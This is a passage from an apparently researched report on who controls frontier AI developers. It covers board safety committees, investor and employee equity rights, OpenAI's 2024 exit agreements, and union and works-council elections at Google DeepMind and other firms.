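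Meta also has a board committee with unusual protection, though it deals with privacy. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case. The settlement required an independent nominating committee to choose the privacy committee's members, and a supermajority to remove them. This made the members less dependent on Mark Zuckerberg but gave users no way to replace them.

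| Developer | Body | Who appoints and removes members | Executives on it | What it can stop | Own staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | SSC | Foundation's board | None since September 2024 | Model releases | None known |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Two internal councils | Management | Yes | Reviews projects and recommends safeguards | Company employees |
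| Microsoft | Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee | Board | None known | Advises the board and management | Unclear |
| Meta | Senior leaders' review | Management | Yes | Development and release | Company employees |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Management | Unclear | Unclear | Company employees |

### Google's external council of 2019

Objectors once got an AI developer's oversight body shut down, although they had no say in who sat on it. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders it had chosen to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies.

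One member of Google's council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

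The employees had asked Google to remove one member of the council, but it removed all eight. Google could do this easily because the council was advisory and no law or contract required it to exist. Staff pressure was enough to make the council not worth keeping, but it gave employees no way to nominate someone they preferred.

OpenAI's employees achieved more in 2023 than the protesters against Google's council did, because a nonprofit must have a board. The directors they forced out had to be replaced, so the employees could bargain over their successors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to that case than to Google's council, since OpenAI could not simply abolish it after a protest.

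### What audit committees suggest

Safety committees are too new to have been studied much, but audit committees do a similar job. Both are small groups of directors who check information that executives sometimes want to present favourably.

American audit committees have stronger formal protection than safety committees. Since reforms in 2002, listed companies have had to fill their audit committees entirely with independent members, and the main stock exchanges generally require at least three. The committee hires the outside auditor, which gives it a source of information that management does not control. These rules apply even to a controlled company such as Anthropic, after a transition period for new listings. The exchanges have no equivalent rules for safety committees.

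Independence seems to help. April Klein (2002) analysed 692 annual observations of large American companies from the early 1990s. Unusual accounting adjustments, a possible sign that managers are manipulating profits, were larger at companies with less independent audit committees. The difference was largest where outside directors were in a minority.

But a chief executive's influence over appointments can undo much of the benefit of an independent, expert committee. Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) found that independent and financially expert audit committees were associated with fewer corrections to company accounts only where the chief executive had no formal role in choosing directors. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-Opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) found that misstated accounts were more likely where more of the committee's members had joined the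 board under the current chief executive.

Neither result proves that the chief executive's influence caused the bad accounts, since executives who dominate appointments may run worse companies in other ways. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) studied the process more directly by interviewing 42 audit committee members, and found a mixture of serious and ceremonial monitoring even after the 2002 reforms.

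This research suggests that keeping executives off an AI developer's safety committee is not enough if they help choose the directors from whom the board picks the committee's members. Altman is not on the SSC, but he is one of the eleven people who vote on its membership.

### The five measures applied

| Measure | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Panels of employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
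| Who may nominate | Foundation directors | Directors | Management |
| Who decides | Foundation's board | Board | Management |
| Smallest group able to replace a majority | Probably six of the 11 Foundation directors | Four of the seven directors, or probably three trustees | Usually the chief executive |
| Contests observed | None known | None known | None known |
| How departures came about | Seven of the nine original members left in the 2024 reorganisation | None known | Resignations, dismissals and closures of whole teams |

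The co-opted share, which is the proportion of members who joined the board under the current chief executive, is misleading for both committees. Among the directors on the SSC, it rose from 2/4 in May 2024 to 3/4 when Altman left the committee that September, because the formula does not count a chief executive as co-opted. The measure therefore makes the committee look more dependent on Altman after he left. With Christiano, and assuming nobody else has left, the share is 4/5. At Anthropic, it is 2/2, although the trust, not Dario Amodei, chose both members as directors.

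## What power do investors and employees gain from equity without control?

After the 2025 restructuring, employees and outside investors owned 74% of OpenAI Group, yet none of them can appoint a director. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can vote, but the founders can outvote them. Equity still gives investors and employees some influence over who runs these companies, mostly through contracts and the threat to withhold money or work.

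### What investors get by contract

Investors in private companies usually negotiate their rights when they buy their shares. The main shareholders give an investor a board seat by signing an agreement to vote for whomever the investor names. Only that investor can then replace its director, and it can do so at any time.

An observer seat is weaker than a board seat. An observer attends board meetings, receives the papers and may speak, but has no vote. The board can usually ask observers to leave during sensitive discussions.

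Investors may also have consent rights, which let them block decisions such as selling the company, rewriting its charter or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. They can use these vetoes to bargain for a change of director, but not to impose one.

Anthropic's early investors had a board seat and a partial veto. According to loops, an earlier version of the company's charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. Anthropic had five directors in 2023, and three of five is only 60%, so if the investors' director objected, all four others had to agree. By October 2026 the charter gave that director less power. If the director disapproved of issuing certain new shares, such as those for employee option plans, the issue triggered protection against dilution, though loops thought an unpublished agreement probably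 gave the director other powers.

Investors usually gain board power as a start-up ages. Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), tracked the boards of American start-ups backed by venture capital. Founders typically controlled the board at first. After the second round of funding, the typical board had an independent director who could break ties between founders and investors. Investors took control at later stages. Each round gives new investors a chance to ask for a seat, and founders who need the money may have to agree.

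The share of Anthropic's board seats guaranteed to investors fell from one in five to one in seven, and then to none when the company listed. OpenAI's investors have had no right to choose directors. One likely reason is that so many investors wanted to buy in that neither company had to offer seats. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003) studied 213 venture capital investments and found that contracts often shifted control to investors if a start-up performed badly. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has had to raise money as a failing company.

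### Withholding the next round of money

An investor without votes can still set conditions on future funding. In 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round had also negotiated a right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years.

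OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Investors' threat to withhold money helped change the company's legal form, but it was probably only part of the reason, since OpenAI also had its own reasons to restructure. Investors got less than a conventional company would have given them, because the attorneys general had insisted that the nonprofit keep its power to appoint directors. The threat did not win investors any board seats.

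The same threat would be weak at Anthropic. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or roughly $45–64 billion a year. Even with no revenue, its reserves would cover those payments for at least two years.

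### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft got no warning of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes huge pressure from investors before his return. The new board then gave Microsoft an observer seat, which would at least have made another surprise less likely. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying OpenAI had made enough progress that it was unnecessary. OpenAI replaced observer seats with regular meetings for its main partners and investors.

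| Investor | Developer | Estimated stake | Vote on directors | Board or observer seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Can join a two-thirds vote to remove one, but cannot appoint any | Observer seat until July 2024 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Mid-to-high teens, June 2026 | Generally none on Class N shares | None known |
| Google | Anthropic | 14% in early 2025 | Generally none on Class N shares | None known |

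The estimate for Amazon comes from Fortune (2026), since Amazon does not disclose its percentage. Google's figure comes from court documents that the *New York Times* reported in March 2025. The documents also showed that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, board seats or observer rights.

Antitrust law gives such partners reasons to avoid board power. The American Clayton Act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size, and regulators also apply it to a company that places different people on both boards. It is less clear whether the Act covers board observers. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report weeks after giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Buyers must also notify the American authorities before making large purchases of voting shares, but generally not before buying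 shares that carry no vote on directors.

When British regulators assess whether an investor has gained "material influence" over a company, they count votes and board seats as evidence. In November 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had such influence over OpenAI but had not since gained control, so the authority had no grounds for a merger investigation.

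Giving up votes doesn't remove the legal risk entirely. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as a remedy in its search monopoly case. The department dropped that request in March 2025.

Anthropic has its own reasons to keep Amazon and Google off its board, because they are its competitors as well as its suppliers. Mowshowitz quotes commitments by Anthropic to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. These three commitments make up more than half of its $450 billion in cloud commitments. A supplier that large can press its views on Anthropic without a vote, though a dispute that damaged Anthropic would also reduce the value of the supplier's stake in it.

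### What happens to the votes when partners sell

Anthropic's Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but no vote except where the law requires one. Libnanews, drawing on the final prospectus, confirms that this was still the rule at the listing. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million of these non-voting shares, which Lichtenberg puts at roughly 5% of Anthropic's equity. The incumbents therefore cannot use the fund's shares to increase their own voting power.

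The missing votes can reappear. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares, and Amazon and Google sell 2 billion Class N shares to pension funds. An investor with 1% of the original Class A shares had 0.499% of the general vote. After the sale, that investor has:

0.499 × 10 ÷ 12 = 0.416%

The founders still have 50.1% of the votes because the weight of their Class F share adjusts, so the pension funds' new votes reduce only the voting power of other Class A holders.

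Such a sale would matter more after the founders' share lapsed. A challenger could then buy a large block of shares from Amazon or Google and gain votes that the seller never had. The trust could still elect most of the board, but the challenger's votes might decide the other three seats.

Partners can also sell because they dislike how the company is run. A German investment site's *Anthropic Aktie* reports that strategic partners including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were buying $26 billion of shares at the offer price and could sell them at any time. The threat of selling probably has little effect at Anthropic, because Heath and colleagues found no sign that it worked at the best-defended companies.

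### How employees hold equity

AI developers pay employees partly in equity, which usually vests, or becomes theirs, over about four years. An option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, carries no vote until the employee buys the share. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later, and carries no vote until the company delivers it.

Suppose an employee receives 40,000 units that vest evenly over four years and leaves after 18 months. The employee keeps 15,000 units and loses 25,000, which are worth $2.5 million at $100 each. The prospect of such a loss discourages anyone from resigning alone in protest, but it also gives the whole staff a reason to resist a board they think is endangering the company's value.

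Even fully vested equity may not carry a vote. OpenAI long paid its staff in profit participation units, which gave them a share of the profits but no say in who sat on the board. Alphabet generally pays employees in non-voting Class C shares, so its stock awards don't dilute Larry Page and Sergey Brin's control. Some private companies require employees who exercise their options to give management their votes until the company goes public, so employee ownership increases management's voting power.

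Microsoft and Amazon employees can vote the ordinary shares they receive. In 2019 a group of Amazon employees used theirs to propose that the company publish a climate plan. The proposal received about 30% of the vote. The employees did not nominate anyone for the board, and they would have needed the support of large institutional investors to win.

### Company-run share sales

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so many depend on sales that the company organises. The company or its chosen investors buy the shares, and the company decides when the sale takes place, who can take part and how much each person can sell.

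In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The limit affected anyone whose shares were worth more than:

$2 million ÷ 0.2 = $10 million

Someone with $30 million of shares could sell less than 7% of them. The people with the largest stakes therefore still held most of that wealth in company shares, and they needed the company's permission to sell more.

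Control over who can take part in share sales gives management an unusual hold over potential critics. A former employee no longer needs a salary or promotion from the company, but may still need an invitation to the next sale. A stock market listing weakens that hold, because staff can sell to anyone once any initial selling restrictions end.

### Anthropic's Class E shares

Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry a vote only on "certain limited matters", according to the company's *Form S-1*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. Employees do not elect directors with their Class E shares, though they can also vote any Class A shares they own.

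Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic allots Class E shares, and therefore votes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees pledge to charity. An employee who has pledged 500,000 shares has about 50 times as many votes as one who has pledged 10,000. Early employees probably have the most votes, since they received shares when the company was worth far less and Anthropic once offered to match some of their donations three to one. A new employee who has pledged nothing may have almost no say.

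This method favours people who have given up a personal claim to part of their wealth. They may be more willing than other shareholders to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety. But they still care about the price, because the charities they support would receive less if it fell.

Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust, but the filing's summary of the structure does not mention this power. The summary says only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove most directors, so his view rests on his reading of the detailed terms.

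If overruling the trust requires both the founders and the employees, either group can block it, and each would have half the power over that decision on the Banzhaf index. But several of the founders manage the employees. In a dispute with the trustees, Dario Amodei would be asking people who work for him to take his side. OpenAI's employees took their chief executive's side in 2023, but their letter had no legal force. A similar revolt at Anthropic could have some legal force through an override.

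### Whose side do employee shareholders take?

Most research has found that employee shareholders protect incumbent managers, though it mainly concerns takeovers. Employee shareholders could instead help a challenger by voting against managers they think are doing badly.

*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005), by Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, explains why workers may help managers resist a takeover. In their model, managers who own little of the company but enjoy running it have a reason to offer workers generous long-term contracts. High wages make the company less attractive to a bidder. They also give workers something to lose, so workers who own shares refuse to sell them to the bidder, and others lobby against the takeover. The model predicts higher wages where managers own less of the company, and lower wages after a takeover.

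A simplified version shows when an employee would support a bidder. Let h be the value of the employee's shares, m the premium that the bidder offers, and L the pay the employee expects to lose. The employee gains from the bid if:

m × h > L

An employee with $50,000 of shares would gain $15,000 from a takeover bid at a 30% premium. If the new owner would probably cut the employee's pay by a total of $40,000, the employee should oppose the bid. An AI researcher with $5 million of shares would gain $1.5 million from the same premium, which could easily outweigh a pay cut.

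Employees of frontier developers may therefore behave more like investors than the workers in Pagano and Volpin's model. They might welcome a challenger who promised a higher share price, but would have a strong financial reason to resist one who wanted to slow the company down.

Polaroid, the camera company, shows how effectively employee shares can block a bidder. In 1988 it put about 14% of its stock into an employee share plan while Shamrock Holdings, the Disney family's investment company, was considering a bid. Delaware law makes a hostile bidder wait three years to complete a merger unless it acquires at least 85% of the voting stock in the initial purchase. If the employees kept their shares, Shamrock needed this fraction of the rest:

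85 ÷ (100 − 14) = 98.8%

A Delaware court upheld the plan in 1989, and Shamrock eventually gave up.

Larger studies suggest that Polaroid was not an isolated case. Saeyoung Chang and David Mayers (1992) found that investors reacted best to new employee share plans at companies whose officers and directors already controlled 10–20% of the votes. Where officers and directors controlled 40% or more, putting more shares into the plan was associated with a worse reaction, perhaps because it entrenched managers who were already hard to remove. Joshua Rauh (2006) tested whether companies use employee pension holdings as a takeover defence. After court rulings in the mid-1990s strengthened Delaware companies' boards against takeovers, employee ownership at those companies fell relative to companies in other states, as one would expect if managers needed that defence less.

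*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), by Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck, compared listed companies where employees controlled at least 5% of the votes with other companies. The first group invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly and were less productive. Faleye and colleagues argue that employees use their votes to protect their wages as well as their shares. But companies sometimes give workers shares in return for pay cuts when business is bad, so some of these companies may have been weaker to begin with.

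E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet (2014) found that employee share plans with less than 5% of a company's shares tended to benefit both employees and shareholders, provided the company had few enough employees for each to feel responsible for its results. Larger plans had little effect on average, partly because companies often created them to save cash or to ally managers with workers against a takeover.

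Employees have occasionally used ownership against management. In 1994, United Airlines' staff accepted pay cuts in exchange for 55% of the company and three of the twelve board seats. Four years later, opposition from the pilots' and machinists' unions helped stop the company's president, John Edwardson, from becoming chief executive. But United's employees also had guaranteed board seats and unions to speak for them, neither of which Anthropic's Class E shares provide.

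### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can use equity to discourage criticism, as OpenAI did. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested. Some had only seven days to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

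Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that let OpenAI cancel vested equity or exclude former staff from share sales. Exclusion could be nearly as bad as losing the shares, since former staff had no other easy way to sell them.

The agreements affected contestability even though nobody is known to have lost equity under them. Anyone who wants to replace a company's leaders needs evidence that they are doing badly, and former employees often have the best evidence. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit also depend on people willing to tell them what is happening inside the company.

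OpenAI removed the provision later that month and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. In June 2024 it told staff that current and former employees would have the same limits in future share sales. It had previously let current staff sell up to $10 million of equity but limited some former employees to $2 million.

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

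Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law protects reports to officials and to certain people within the company, but not interviews with journalists or letters to shareholders. Former employees of an unlisted company may also still need its permission to sell their shares.

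## Do employees have representative bodies, and are the seats contested?

At most AI developers, employees' shares give them little say over who sits on the board. To choose their own representatives, employees need a body such as a union or works council. Alphabet's staff have several, but no public record shows one at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though one could exist without being publicly disclosed.

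### Unions and staff councils at Google

American employees and contractors of Google founded the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that it began with more than 200 workers, would have an elected board, and belonged to a local branch of the Communications Workers of America, a large American union.

Members elect the union's board, but the union can't make Google negotiate. American employers have to bargain with a union only if it has majority support in a defined group of workers, called a bargaining unit, and most of Google's staff have never joined. The union has won majority support in some small groups of contractors. In April 2023, for example, YouTube Music workers in Texas, whom Google hired through the outsourcing company Cognizant, voted 41–0 to join. Google refused to bargain, arguing that it was not their employer.

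Google DeepMind's staff in London may soon have a stronger position. In Britain, a union gets bargaining rights when an employer recognises it, either voluntarily or on the orders of the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body. Two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), first sought recognition across Google's British business. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records their application. It can't have succeeded, because LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

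That month the unions tried again with DeepMind alone. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) makes clear that the 98% vote in favour of unionising was a vote of the union's own members at DeepMind, so reports that the company's staff had voted to unionise were premature. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise.

Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the committee to impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). By 1 December a staff vote was approaching. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that more votes for than against would let the unions negotiate for 1,200 people.

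A yes vote would not give staff a seat on any body that governs DeepMind or Alphabet. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC reports that business strategy and corporate governance are outside the scope. Many of the staff involved want much more, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists demands for an end to Israeli and American military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics oversight body, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The reported demands do not specify who would choose the ethics body's members, so its seats could be as closed as those on a safety committee.

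A union recognition vote can also fail. In November 2026, British staff at the video game company Rockstar rejected recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a 93.2% turnout, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

A third union, Prospect, is recruiting in the rest of Google's British business. Since 30 October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that employers who keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Google reached an access agreement with Prospect within days. The agreement covers about 7,000 staff but excludes those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. Prospect can now talk to these staff but can't yet negotiate for them.

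Stan reports that Google also has what its spokesperson called "internal employee representative groups". Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions a "Googler Forum", which is probably one of them. How people get seats on it is unknown. British employees without a union can request formal arrangements for their employer to inform and consult them, according to CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, but these arrangements don't give them a right to bargain.

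Google's job advert for an *HR Market Consultant (Fixed Term Contract)* confirms that the company has works councils in Germany. Google has also agreed to a European Works Council, which represents staff across several countries. UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, reports that the agreement unusually includes Britain and Switzerland, and that employees were to elect their representatives within six months. Google must inform and consult the council about decisions that affect European staff, but the council can't block them.

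### The other developers

Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America in June 2022, while seeking regulators' approval to buy the games company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft promised not to campaign against the union at Activision and to accept simpler ways for workers to show majority support. In January 2023 it recognised a union of about 300 game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax, and larger groups of game developers later unionised too. These unions do not represent Microsoft's AI researchers.

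Amazon warehouse workers have held a contested election for union president. In April 2022, workers at a New York warehouse voted 2,654 to 2,131 to join the new Amazon Labor Union. Amazon disputed the result and refused to bargain. Some members then formed a reform group and sued the union's leaders for failing to hold elections. In July 2024, the group's candidate, Connor Spence, won the presidency. The founding president, Chris Smalls, did not run.

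Prospect reached an access agreement with Meta in September 2026 that covers about 5,000 British staff. As at Google, the agreement gives the union a chance to recruit but no bargaining rights.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Paris and Munich, where local law may already entitle or require their staff to hold elections. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic favour organising, partly because they worry about corporate governance that would centralise power. This account is anonymous, second-hand and from a competitor's employee, so it's only weak evidence of a union drive.

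Mistral should have an elected staff committee, because French law requires one at any company of its size. Mistral's job advert for an employment lawyer lists advice on the committee among the duties. The committee's membership and election results are not public.

### How German and French elections work

German employees can elect a works council at any site with at least five permanent staff. A company can't avoid this by agreeing to some other form of consultation, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) explains. But a council is formed only if somebody starts an election.

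Members serve four-year terms. At a site with more than 100 voters, a list of candidates needs signatures from 5% of them or from 50, whichever is fewer. If two or more lists stand, each wins seats roughly in proportion to its votes. The electoral board divides each list's vote total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results.

Suppose 300 employees are electing nine members, and 15 of the employees sign a challenger's list. The incumbents' list gets 120 votes and the challenger's gets 60.

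| Votes divided by | Incumbents' list | Challenger's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 17 | 9 |

The nine highest results are 120, 60, 60, 40, 30, 30, 24, 20 and 20, so the incumbents get six seats and the challenger's list gets three. In a company board election, a rival slate with a third of the votes would normally get no seats.

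If only one list stands in a works council election, employees vote for individual candidates on it. The seats are still contested if the list has more candidates than seats, so counting only elections with several lists would understate the number of contested seats.

French law requires a staff committee, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), once a company has had at least 11 employees for 12 consecutive months. Elections are usually held every four years, according to Service-Public's *CSE elections in companies with 11 or more employees*. The employer must organise the election and chairs the committee, as PayFit's *Comité social et économique (CSE)* explains.

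In French workplace elections, manual and clerical workers vote separately from engineers and managers, according to the text of the law on French Business Law. Only unions may put forward lists in the first round. Other employees can stand only in a second round, which is held if the unions offer no candidates, leave seats unfilled, or attract votes from fewer than half of the electorate. At an AI company with few union members, most seats may be decided in the second round.

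France used to limit members of larger committees to three consecutive terms. A law of October 2025 removed the limit, so members can now be re-elected any number of times.

Germany and France both protect employees who stand for election to these bodies and lose. A German employer generally can't dismiss an unsuccessful candidate with ordinary notice until six months after the result. In France, an employer needs a labour inspector's permission to dismiss a candidate during the six months after the nomination. Elected members are protected for longer.

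### Britain, the United States and China

A British recognition vote decides whether a union may bargain, not who holds its offices. Until recently, a union using the legal procedure needed a majority of votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40% condition. In a unit of 1,200 with 50% turnout, a union can now win with 301 votes instead of 480.

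Once an employer recognises a union, a rival union generally can't use the legal procedure to replace it. The workers first have to end the existing arrangement, and they can sometimes ask for a ballot on whether to end it. Some drivers at the delivery company Evri Premium asked for a ballot on Unite's bargaining rights in April 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026). Pharmacists at the retailer Boots voted in 2018 to end recognition of a staff association that the company favoured, then voted for a different union the following year.

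Union members elect their officials separately. Unite says its members elect their workplace representatives, and British law requires unions to elect their general secretaries by secret postal ballot at least every five years. Sharon Graham won Unite's 2021 election for general secretary with about 38% of the vote, against about 34% and 29% for the other two candidates, so the effective number of candidates was 3.0. But only about 12% of members voted, and DeepMind's staff would be a tiny part of a union with around a million members.

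In the United States, a company that creates a staff council risks breaking the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which bars employers from dominating or supporting a "labor organization". The term covers any body in which employees take part and which deals with the employer over matters such as pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied the ban to Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up committees of employees and managers to discuss subjects such as absence and pay.

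An American AI developer therefore can't simply copy a German works council. It could probably let staff elect a panel that dealt only with the safety of its models, because model safety is not a condition of employment. A panel that also discussed whether employees may refuse a project would be less clearly lawful. The company might avoid the problem by giving the panel the final decision, since the Board held in 2001 that committees with delegated management powers were not "dealing with" the employer. That would be a much larger concession than consulting staff.

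American law helps challengers more inside independent unions. Since 1959, local unions have had to elect their officers by secret ballot at least every three years, give members a reasonable opportunity to nominate candidates, and distribute candidates' campaign material at the candidates' expense. But the 1935 Act gives supervisors and managers no right to unionise, which may exclude many senior researchers.

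China gives employees a place on some company boards but prevents organised competition for it. Under the Company Law in force since July 2024, a company with at least 300 employees must have an employee director, unless it has a supervisory board that includes employee representatives. The staff, or delegates they elect, choose this director. But every union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, so employees can't form a rival union to back a challenger. The law applies only to companies incorporated in mainland China. The parent companies of Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax are Cayman Islands companies, so employee directors are mandatory only at their mainland subsidiaries, if at all.

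### Why union leaders rarely lose

Fair election rules often fail to produce an opposition. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group comes to control every large organisation, even an organisation founded to promote democracy. His main evidence came from socialist parties and unions in Germany. Thousands of members can't manage daily business together, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials gain expertise and take control of the organisation's newspaper and meetings. They also come to depend on their posts, since losing an election could mean going back to a factory.

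In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception, the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Two permanent parties competed for its national offices. Incumbents regularly lost, and the parties alternated in power for decades.

Lipset and his co-authors found that the printers' union differed from other unions in several ways. Its parties survived defeat, so an organised group was always ready to run again. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, and their clubs and newsletters let them discuss union politics without going through the leaders. Officials also earned little more than skilled printers, so a defeated president could return to the trade without losing much income.

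We can't tell from one union which of these conditions mattered most, or whether a different union could create them deliberately. The printers' system did not last. Computers replaced much of their work, the parties declined, and in 1987 the union merged into the CWA, which now includes the Alphabet Workers Union.

In *Comparative Union Democracy* (1975), J. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner compared many unions by how close their elections for top posts were. They argued that elections can be close even without permanent parties if several officials of equal rank sit just below the leader, since each has enough experience and support to run. A union with one obvious deputy is more likely to have an orderly succession with no real contest.

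### How competitive are works council elections?

Turnout in German works council elections is much higher than in most union elections. It was around 70% or higher in the 2018 and 2022 rounds, according to surveys by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. At most sites, employees voted for individuals instead of competing lists, and more than half of the winners had already served on the council. These figures predate the round of March to May 2026.

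They also cover only workplaces that held an election. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, so most have no seats to contest. Those with councils tend to be large and employ about two fifths of the workforce.

An employer may also try to prevent a first election. In 2021 the grocery delivery company Gorillas asked a Berlin court to stop one and lost. *Gorillas employees elect works council* (Deistler, 2021) cites a report that only 5% of the company's Berlin employees voted in the election for the 19-member council. At that turnout, just over 2.5% of them could have chosen most of the council.

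Elections for employee representatives can be strongly contested at a large technology company. Several lists competed in the 2024 election at Tesla's factory near Berlin, and non-union lists won just under 60% of the seats, according to provisional results reported by Nordot. The union IG Metall failed to increase its influence. This suggests that union success is a poor test of contestability, since voters could choose between lists and many preferred non-union ones.

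In France, the lack of candidates is a bigger problem. When nobody stands in either round of the election, the employer files an official report saying so. By 2020, employers had set up roughly 80,000 staff committees and filed about 40,000 of these reports, according to the official committee evaluating France's 2017 labour reforms. The reports came mainly from small companies and don't show whether employees were satisfied, afraid or too busy to stand.

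French unions compete with each other where they are present. In the national results for 2021–2024, the two largest, the CFDT and the CGT, won about 27% and 22% of the vote.

### Do employee directors change company decisions?

None of the American developers has a director whom its staff elected. Mistral may not need one either. French law requires public limited companies of around Mistral's size to give employees seats on the board, but the requirement doesn't apply to Mistral's more flexible legal form, the *société par actions simplifiée*. A job-board listing, Mistral AI's *HR People Ops*, puts the company's workforce at between 1,001 and 5,000.

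The best evidence on the effects of employee directors comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their employee directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. To account for other differences between the two periods, it makes the same comparison among private limited companies, which the reform did not affect.

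Jäger and his co-authors found that employee directors had little or no effect on wages and did not reduce profits. Companies with employee directors held considerably more capital, such as buildings and machinery. This contradicts the common prediction that investors will put less money into a company if workers can use board seats to claim a share of the returns.

Shareholders could outvote the employee directors in these companies, which may explain why wages barely changed. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that the stock market valued German companies where employees held almost half of the board seats about 31% lower than those where they held a third. But only larger companies must give employees that many seats, so the two groups also differ in size. Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian workers with board representation earned more, but mainly because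 their companies were larger and more unionised.

An employee director at an AI developer would probably have more influence through access to information than through a single vote. These studies measured wages, profits and investment, so they offer no direct evidence on whether such a director would change decisions about dangerous models.

### Do AI developers' staff have what the printers had?

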